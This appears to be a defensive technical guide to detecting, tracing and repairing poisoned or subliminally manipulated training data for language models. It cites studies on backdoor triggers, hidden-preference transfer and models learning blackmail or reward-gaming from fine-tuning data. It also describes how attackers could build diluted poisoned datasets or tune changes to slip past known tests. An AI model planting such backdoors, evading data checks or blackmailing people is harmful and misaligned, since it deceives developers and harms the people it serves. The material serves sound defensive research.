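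In *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda present GradDiff, an unsupervised method for identifying the hidden trait. They tested it on the poisoned and clean datasets from Phantom Transfer. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) reports the detailed results, but it is an AI-written summary of the post, so they deserve some caution. The study used 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with a clean answer, and Gemma-3-12B as both teacher and student.

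GradDiff labeled the patterns it found without being given the targets. The labels were British spelling for the United Kingdom, devotional language for Catholicism, US politics for Reagan and Soviet history for Stalin. A competing method, ActDiff, produced labels less clearly connected to the targets.

These themes support the idea that Phantom Transfer works through word associations that many models share. They also show how much a filter can miss. When Draganov and colleagues built the pro-UK dataset, they told the model judge to look for British spellings such as "colour" and "whilst", and discarded every answer in which it found signs of a preference for the UK. Either the judge overlooked some spellings, or the remaining answers leaned towards British usage too slightly for a judge to notice in any single answer.

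However, GradDiff relied on clean answers from the same teacher, which buyers can rarely obtain. Buyers can ask the same questions of a different model that they trust, but that model will also differ from the teacher in style, knowledge and habits. The gradient difference would then reflect all of these as well as any hidden preference.

Draganov and colleagues also recommend studying which concepts training data encourages. They cite Bergen and colleagues (2026), who use a model's internal representations to describe the concepts in preference data (pairs of answers with the better one marked) and to shape what the model learns from it.

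### Finding the records responsible

After an alarm, the tester may want to know which records caused it. Training data attribution estimates how much each record contributed to a given behaviour. Influence functions, one family of attribution methods, use gradients to predict how the model would change if a record had slightly more or less weight in training.

These estimates are often unreliable for single records. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that influence functions identify relevant training data on average, but that the results depend on the behaviour, model size and method. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) describes scores for single documents as too noisy to show which parts of a pre-training collection support which abilities. Riedl therefore added up the scores within 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 formats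 and 24 topics. As a partial check, Riedl made the model unlearn topics with high scores, which harmed the matching ability more than unlearning randomly chosen documents on the same topics did. A tester may likewise do better to score records in groups, such as by supplier, batch or type of request, than one at a time.

In the GhostBusters study, attribution worked well on single documents. According to Barlark, the researchers ranked documents by several methods, including the attribution method MAGIC, their own variant SwapMagic, and a model judge. They then replaced the top 1%, about 40 documents, with their clean counterparts and retrained the model. In the reverse experiment, they started with clean data and replaced half of it with poisoned documents. The table shows how often the retrained models named the target.

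| How the researchers chose documents | Poisoned data, 1% replaced (63% before) | Clean data, 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Model judge | 54% | 5% |
| At random | 61% | 0% |

Replacing about 40 well-chosen documents halved the effect. A random half of the poisoned documents had no measurable effect, but a well-chosen half had more effect than the full poisoned dataset. An attacker could use the same method to build a dataset that is half clean and still works. So if a tester's trial on a random sample of a supplier's data finds nothing, that is weak evidence that a subset the supplier later selects from that data is clean.

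Replacing documents with their clean counterparts usually worked better than deleting them. Part of the benefit came from the added clean data, since replacing documents at random also helped. The researchers acknowledge that their methods were slow and expensive, and that Phantom Transfer is an unusually easy case for estimating how changes to the data affect training. Their first results in more realistic settings were negative.

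A ranking may also apply to only one training run. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers, without a teacher. They estimated how much each number pushed the model towards an animal, then changed the model's favourite animal by leaving some of the numbers out of the training loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same model. After replacing the top-ranked records, a tester should therefore retrain with new seeds before concluding that those records were the cause.

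**Swapping whole groups of answers.** A tester without clean counterparts can compare sources instead. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a June 2026 research update, studied unwanted habits that Gemini 3 Flash acquires during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on the same 10,000 questions each time and varied the source of the answers. The questions came from the public training data for Olmo, another developer's language model.

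When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. It did neither when trained on the original Olmo answers, and answers from two other models led to similar results. The answers were therefore the main cause of both behaviors.

The researchers then narrowed down where the two habits came from. Replacing the Gemini answers to the 734 questions for which either source mentioned a date removed the confusion about the year. Replacing the answers to 540 questions that involved role-play removed the blackmail. But when they deleted the same questions instead, both habits remained almost unchanged. They suggest that related behaviour in the remaining answers makes up for the deleted ones.

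Attribution can fail when many parts of a dataset teach the same thing, because deleting any one part makes little difference and so each part seems harmless. Replacing the answers instead teaches the model something else, which makes the effect easier to measure.

A third habit, expressing negative emotion after repeated criticism, depended on the questions and hardly at all on where the answers came from. A control that uses the same questions as the suspect data would have the same kind of problem, so comparing the two would not reveal it. If an attacker may have influenced the list of questions, the tester also needs a control that uses different questions.

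### Why to test the final mixture

A developer rarely trains on one supplier's data alone, and clean data can bring out the effect of poison that seemed harmless, as it did in the experiment with examples of cheating. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, give the full design:

- The poisoned examples were answers that gamed the stated grading criterion. Each came with an instruction that openly asked the model to do so, known as an inoculation prompt. Developers use such prompts so that a model links bad behaviour to the instruction and behaves well without it.
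- The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary instruction to be helpful.
- Every training set had 970 examples, so all models trained for the same number of steps. Only the share of poisoned examples varied, with three training runs for each share.

Untrained Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 6.7% after training on poisoned examples alone and 15.7% after training on data with 20% poisoned examples. It stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary instruction, so a tester who used only that instruction would have missed the change. A similar instruction that didn't mention cheating produced a rate of 9.5%. These are each run's highest rates during training, so they probably overstate the final effect somewhat.

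In one of the experiments with stronger results, a teacher instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for equally long on Michael's lists alone had no effect, so the extra training steps didn't cause the change.

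The effect doesn't require a teacher with a hidden preference. An image classifier trained on 500 mislabeled digits with a white patch in one corner misread 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as sevens. That share rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch to the training data.

**The regression explanation.** In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers always occurs together with the name Michael. The student therefore can't tell which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues model this with ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large changes to the model. Let u be the weight on the task and v the weight on the name. With p poisoned and n clean records, the regression minimises

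p(1 − u − v)² + (a + n)u² + cv².

The first term is the error on poisoned records, which have both features and should show the trait. The nu² part is the error on clean records, which have the task but not the trait. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists changing each weight. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task affects far more of the text than a name does. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

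v = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n)).

An ordinary conversation with Michael contains the name but not the number task, so v is the share of the trait that appears there. With the researchers' values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned records alone give v = 0.03, meaning the model attributes almost all of the German to the number task. Adding 100,000 clean records raises v to 0.76, because they show that the task alone doesn't lead to German. The close match with the measured 72% doesn't support the model, since the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

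If the clean records only partly resemble the poisoned ones, n shrinks accordingly. The cheating experiment is consistent with this. When the researchers replaced the clean examples with each of four public datasets, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 15.7% to 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding tasks, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with maths problems. A tester therefore can't substitute whatever clean data is at hand for the planned mixture.

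The formula doesn't predict that a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, learned the backdoor without any clean data when given 50,000 or more poisoned lists. The experiments on language models also used two small models and poisoned data that the researchers constructed, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary training.

Testing each batch separately is still necessary, because mixing can also hide a problem. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal transfer. A developer who tested only that mixture would accept the poisoned batch and might later use it undiluted. Separate tests also help identify the supplier responsible.

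With ten batches, a tester can reasonably train one model on each batch alone, one on the full mixture, and ten more on the mixture with a different batch left out each time. That takes 21 trial models for each seed, plus controls. If a behaviour appears in the full mixture and disappears when one batch is left out, that batch contributes to it, though it may only provide the contrast that makes another batch harmful.

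The mixture also suggests which triggers to try. In the German experiment, the backdoor disappeared in all nine settings tested without names. A useful trigger of this kind must appear in the poisoned records but not in similar clean ones. The tester should list the system prompts, templates, names and source tags that occur in only one batch, then question the mixture's trial models with each. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but have not tested this.

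### What a clean trial does not prove

If a trial model behaves like its controls, that result applies only to that model, the way it was trained and the questions it was asked. For example, if none of its 300 answers shows a preference, the true rate for such questions could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The model could also show a preference when a question contains a trigger that wasn't tested.

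A larger model may also learn something from the data that a small trial model didn't. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* studied 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and found that larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three sizes of Gemma-3 when they tried to transfer a preference for each of 30 public figures. The transfer worked for a larger proportion of the figures in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 12- or 4-billion-parameter models. If testing at full size is too expensive, the tester can train trial models of several sizes and check whether any difference from the controls grows with model size.

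A developer might use the suspect questions for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from their scores. Training a trial model to imitate the supplied answers doesn't show what it would learn this way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which could help in such cases.

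If the control data contains the same tampering as the suspect data, models trained on the two will not differ, so the trial will not reveal the tampering.

### Undetectable backdoors need a dishonest trainer

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, under standard cryptographic assumptions. This result seems to make all such testing hopeless. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor that lets any customer get a loan by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

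They give two main constructions. The first uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. Someone who can only query the original and altered models can't feasibly find a single input on which they differ. The second applies to a training method called random Fourier features. The company follows the method faithfully on the customer's data, but secretly chooses the random numbers it uses. Even given the training data and all the model's parameters, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model.

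In both cases, the attacker does the training. A tester who trains a trial model controls the code, the starting parameters and the random numbers, while the attacker supplies only records. The theorems therefore don't show that poisoned data can escape detection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through data would probably fail to meet their strict standard, because methods such as spectral signatures can find them. However, later attacks largely evade spectral signatures. Kaneko's proof supports the tester more strongly, though it concerns reconstructing a known backdoor rather than detecting one.

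The result does matter if the data supplier also provides the starting model or offers to run the trial as a service. Further training may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. The tester should choose a starting model from an independent source, and generate the random seeds and run the training without the supplier's help.

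## Deciding whether to accept, repair or reject the data

An alarm means a test gave a result that would be unusual for clean data. The chance that someone manipulated the data also depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose a company tests 10,000 datasets, and attackers have manipulated 1 in 100 of them. The test has 95% power and a 5% false positive rate.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
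| Manipulated | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, come from manipulated datasets. A pass is more informative, since only about 0.05% of the datasets that pass are manipulated. But that 0.05% applies only to changes large enough for the test to detect 95% of the time.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for programs that search computer logs for break-ins. In his example, two break-ins a day leave traces in 20 of a million log entries. Even a program that caught every trace would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. Catching only 70% of the traces would still leave 58% of alarms right, so the false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate, as it does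 for datasets. If the company raises its threshold until the false positive rate is 0.5%, power falls to about 79%, but 61% of alarms are right.

A second test can help as much as a stricter threshold. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both tests will flag about 90 manipulated datasets and 25 clean ones, so 78% of the datasets flagged twice will be manipulated. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Repeating the test with new synthetic and reference records removes false alarms caused by sampling noise, but a generator error or a faulty reference will cause the same false alarm again. If half of the false alarms have causes like these, only 26% of the datasets flagged twice will be manipulated.

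Collecting more records doesn't solve this problem either, because honest generators can create the same link by mistake. The A and B data favoured manipulation over chance by more than 500 million to one, which easily outweighs a base rate of 1 in 100, but that comparison leaves out such mistakes. If honest generators created the link in 5 datasets out of 100 and attackers created it in 1 out of 100, manipulation would explain only one such link in six, however many records the tester counted.

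The company can act before it is certain that the data was manipulated. If using manipulated data would cost more than about six times as much as replacing the dataset, a 16% chance of manipulation is enough to justify replacing it. In most other cases, the company should first find out where the change came from.

### Finding where the change happened

The tester can measure the association at every stage where the data was kept. The results for the hospital's table might be as follows.

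| Stage | Correlation between smoking and cough |
|---|---|
| Paper charts | 0.33 |
| Records used to train the generator | 0.33 |
| Ten tables regenerated from those records | 0.27 on average |
| Released table | 0.10 |

The training records match the charts, and the regenerated tables contain only the generator's ordinary error. The released table's value is well outside the 0.18 to 0.36 expected from a run without manipulation. Someone may have altered the finished file, or the provider may have used different settings or released an unusual run. If the provider kept the random seed, settings and software version, repeating the run should produce nearly the same table, and sometimes an identical file.

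If the regenerated tables also had a correlation of 0.10, the problem would instead be in the generator or its settings. If the training records had a correlation of 0.10 and the charts 0.33, someone or something changed the records before generation.

The regenerated tables weaken the link between smoking and coughing by about a fifth. If the released table weakens that link by 70% but most other links by only about a fifth, a generally poor generator is unlikely to be the cause.

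Good records make this search much easier. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed, append-only log of changes to the data, with each revision signed by the person who made it. It also advises against storing suspicious data, but an investigator will need a copy, which the company should keep well away from its training data.

The tester can also compare batches. Suppose the 1,000 A and B records arrived in five batches of 200. If all 100 altered records were in one batch, the correlation would be 1 in that batch and 0 in the others. If they were spread evenly, it would be about 0.2 in every batch. A correlation confined to one batch points to one supplier, while a similar correlation in every batch points to a shared source or generator.

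*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar approach for data with no obvious pair to count. The method groups records by origin, such as the device or account that supplied them, and trains a model with and without each group. It discards a group if the model is more accurate without it.

If no trusted data is available, they measure accuracy on part of the suspect data but exclude the group they are judging, because poisoned evaluation data can make a better classifier score lower. In a small simulation, they mixed 30 poisoned points with 200 legitimate ones, then used half of the data for training and half for evaluation. Removing the poisoned points from training moved the classifier's dividing line from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. Yet measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation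 data still contained poisoned points. When they removed those as well, measured accuracy rose to 93%.

The method assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sources and wants to make the model less accurate. The A and B manipulation leaves accuracy unchanged, so for data like this the tester should compare associations between groups instead.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on what the tester knows about the correct data.

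| Action | When it suits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop records | The tester has traced the change to one batch | Altered records elsewhere look ordinary and stay in |
| Reweight to a trusted joint table | A few known pairs are wrong, and the correct shares are known | Other features stay wrong |
| Force independence | The two features should be unrelated | Erases the link if it was real |
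| Regenerate from clean sources | Clean records or a trusted teacher are available | The new generator has errors of its own |
| Reject the supply | Someone tampered deliberately, or the extent is unknown | The replacement may have the same source |

Reweighting makes some records count more than others in later analysis or training. Each record's weight is the correct share of its combination divided by the observed share. In the manipulated A and B data, each combination where A and B match has a share of 0.30 instead of 0.25, so its records get a weight of 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.833. Each mixed combination has a share of 0.20, so its records get a weight of 0.25 / 0.20, or 1.25. The 600 matching records then count as 500, and so do the 400 mixed records, which restores the original table.

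Unequal weights make estimates less precise. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give roughly the same precision, is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (600 × 0.833² + 400 × 1.25²) = 960,

where w is a record's weight. The repair therefore keeps 96% of the effective sample size. For the hospital's table, where an attacker erased the link between smoking and coughing, the figure is about 90%. Each of the 60 remaining smokers with a cough has to count as two patients, so any estimate for that group still rests on only 60 records. If the attacker had removed all of them, no weight could bring them back.

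The repair copies any error in the trusted table into the data. If the correct shares come from 200 reference records, the sampling error in the correlation between A and B is about 0.07. The tester should check the repaired data against different reference records, because it will automatically match the ones used for the repair.

Reweighting can also damage features that were correct, because weights apply to whole records and can't undo a change to a single value. Suppose a third feature, C, originally occurred in 60% of the matching records and 40% of the mixed ones, or 50% of all records. The attacker changes only the B values of 100 mixed records, so C's overall frequency stays at 50%. But these records, of which 40% have C, now count as matching, and the share of matching records with C falls to about 57%. Reweighting corrects the table of A and B but lowers C's overall frequency to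 48.3%, which the attacker had left unchanged at 50%.

*The Balloon Effect* (2026), a study of preferences carried by number lists, found a comparable problem in generated data. Fixing the values that carried a preference did not remove the teacher's influence. Students of a teacher that favoured ravens became more likely to choose snails instead.

Weights on training records may lose some of their effect if a neural network trains for long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, making errors on one animal count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data, most networks made about the same predictions regardless of the weights. Once a network makes no errors on the training records, it hardly matters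 how much each error would count.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) supports this with a simplified mathematical model, in which weighting speeds up the learning of rare classes but doesn't change where training ends up.

These studies weighted classes, so they are only indirect evidence about repairing an association. A model that predicts B from A alone can't fit every record, so the weights continue to matter. With 100 columns, a large network could memorise the records, and the repair could fade as training continues. Stopping early helps. Byrd and Lipton note that a language model usually trained for three or four passes through the data needed over 100 before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights.

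They also found that removing records from one class had a lasting effect, whereas weights did not. In the A and B data, the tester could randomly delete 200 of the 600 matching records, leaving 400 matching and 400 mixed. This makes A and B independent, but it loses more data than reweighting and removes only about 33 of the 100 altered records.

### When deleting answers fails

Deletion is less dependable for generated text, because the answers that remain come from the same teacher. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a model-based filter that removed only 1 of 1,200 records of an agent's work. Students picked up the teacher's unsafe behaviour at an average rate of 41.8% after the removal, compared with 35.5% before. For one random seed, the rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, probably because training runs vary widely.

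As the section on trial models explained, Google DeepMind's June 2026 study of Gemini 3 Flash removed two unwanted habits by replacing small groups of answers, but not by deleting the same questions. For most of the groups they chose, the researchers trained four versions of the model:

- Gemini answers in the group, and answers from Olmo's training data everywhere else
- Olmo answers in the group, and Gemini answers everywhere else
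- no questions from the group, and Gemini answers everywhere else
- no questions from the group, and Olmo answers everywhere else.

The first version showed that a small group of answers could also cause a habit. Gemini's answers to the questions involving dates, about 7% of the total, were enough to produce the confusion about the year, and its answers to the role-play questions, about 5%, were enough to produce blackmail.

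The researchers call this an informal update and its results preliminary. They chose the groups by guesswork and still don't know which of the remaining answers cause the habits to persist after deletion. The result for dates is the more specific of the two, since no other group affected that habit more than expected. But almost every change affected blackmail, even using Gemini answers for just 89 questions from a safety dataset.

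Conmy repeated the blackmail experiment with public models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. The teacher, Gemma 4, blackmailed in nearly every test. Training on its answers to 20,000 questions raised the student's rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play questions left the rate at 26%, but replacing their answers with those of a Qwen model cut it to 8.7%, still about four times Qwen's own rate. In a separate experiment on negative emotion, filtering out twice as many answers barely helped.

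These results favour regenerating answers over deleting them. Regeneration can be cheap. Conmy paid about $3 to generate one set of 20,000 answers and $30 to train on it. If the tester can't tell which questions matter, a trusted teacher can answer all of them again. But the new teacher will pass on some of its own habits, and new answers won't remove a problem that comes from the questions, such as the negative emotion in the Google DeepMind study.

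### When to reject the supply

Once the tester confirms a manipulation, the original base rate of 1 in 100 no longer applies to the rest of the data, because someone who altered one pair of features may have altered others, including features that nobody labeled. The buyer should normally reject the whole supply and re-examine earlier deliveries from the same source. A generator error is easier to repair, provided the tester can measure how far it extends.

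The buyer should also reject data when it needs a repair but no trusted reference exists, or when the supplier refuses to provide the logs needed to trace a serious discrepancy. In both cases, the buyer has a reason to doubt the data and no way to resolve that doubt, though neither case proves that anyone acted dishonestly.

NSA guidance suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. An honest supplier could sign this without knowing about a subtle manipulation, so certification can't replace testing.

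### If the manipulator knows the tests

An attacker who has the reference records can run the tests in advance and weaken the manipulation until the data passes. Knowing only the number of records is almost as useful. With 1,350 records in each dataset and 100 features, testing every pair of features detects a change in correlation from 0 to 0.2 about 80% of the time. If the attacker raises the correlation only to 0.1, the test detects the change less than 4% of the time.

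The tester can publish the general methods, but should keep three things private:

- the reference records
- the list of high-priority pairs
- the subgroups to be tested separately.

An attacker who knows the subgroups can make the changes cancel within each one, as they cancelled between women and men in the earlier example. The tester can also choose new subgroups for each delivery. If there are 780 ways to split patients by two features, a random choice of 40 has a 5% chance of including the split that an attacker used. Over 20 deliveries with the same manipulation, the chance of including it at least once rises to about 65%. The change must still be large enough to detect within the subgroup.

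Repeated attempts also reveal information about the test and give manipulated data more chances to pass. If a test misses a manipulation 5% of the time, an attacker who submits 14 freshly generated versions has about an even chance of getting at least one through. The tester should limit resubmissions, count every attempt in the error rates and replace the reference records periodically. Telling suppliers exactly which pair failed helps them fix honest mistakes, but it can also help a dishonest supplier avoid the test.

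Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that the tester didn't choose the tests after seeing the results. The tester can write down the private plan in advance and publish its cryptographic hash, so that an auditor can later check the plan against the hash. Secrecy offers little protection against an insider such as the hospital clerk, who may be able to see or change the reference records.

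A pass covers only certain kinds and sizes of change, however well the tester protects the plan. Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by the information a simple detector would need to find them. Level 0 changes the number of records, level 1 changes the marginal distribution of a feature, and level 2 changes the joint distribution of two features while preserving their marginals. Higher levels involve three or more features. Data that passes a level 2 test may still contain a higher-level change, or a level 2 change too small for the test to detect.

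### What a test report should state

Readers can judge the result only if the report shows what the tests could have missed. The examples below use a hypothetical table of 100 yes/no features.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact data tested | File hash, supplier, delivery date and 1,350 records |
| The reference, and why the tester trusts it | 1,350 patients' paper charts, which the clerk who edits the database cannot alter |
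| The features and how they were labeled | 100 database columns, with no classifier involved |
| The tests, and when the tester chose them | All 4,950 pairs, chosen before the data arrived |
| The false positive rate | 5% for the whole set of tests, after a Bonferroni correction |
| The power for stated changes | 80% for a correlation that rises from 0 to 0.2, and under 4% for a rise to 0.1 |
| Ordinary generator error | The range for each pair in ten honest runs |
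| The results, including the worst ones | The ten largest changes, with their uncertainty |
| Failed attempts and repairs | One earlier version rejected, no reweighting |
| What the tests did not cover | Sets of three or more features, and changes made before staff wrote the charts |
| Who did the testing, and what is private | An independent laboratory, with the subgroup list available to an auditor |

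For generated text, the report should also name the starting model, training method, number of seeds, control data and questions used in any trial.

The conclusion should use the same terms as the table. "No pair changed by more than chance and ordinary generator error would explain, and the test would probably have missed changes in correlation of 0.1 or less" is more accurate than "the data is clean", which overstates the result. A reader who thinks this supplier is riskier than most can combine the stated power and false positive rate with a higher base rate.
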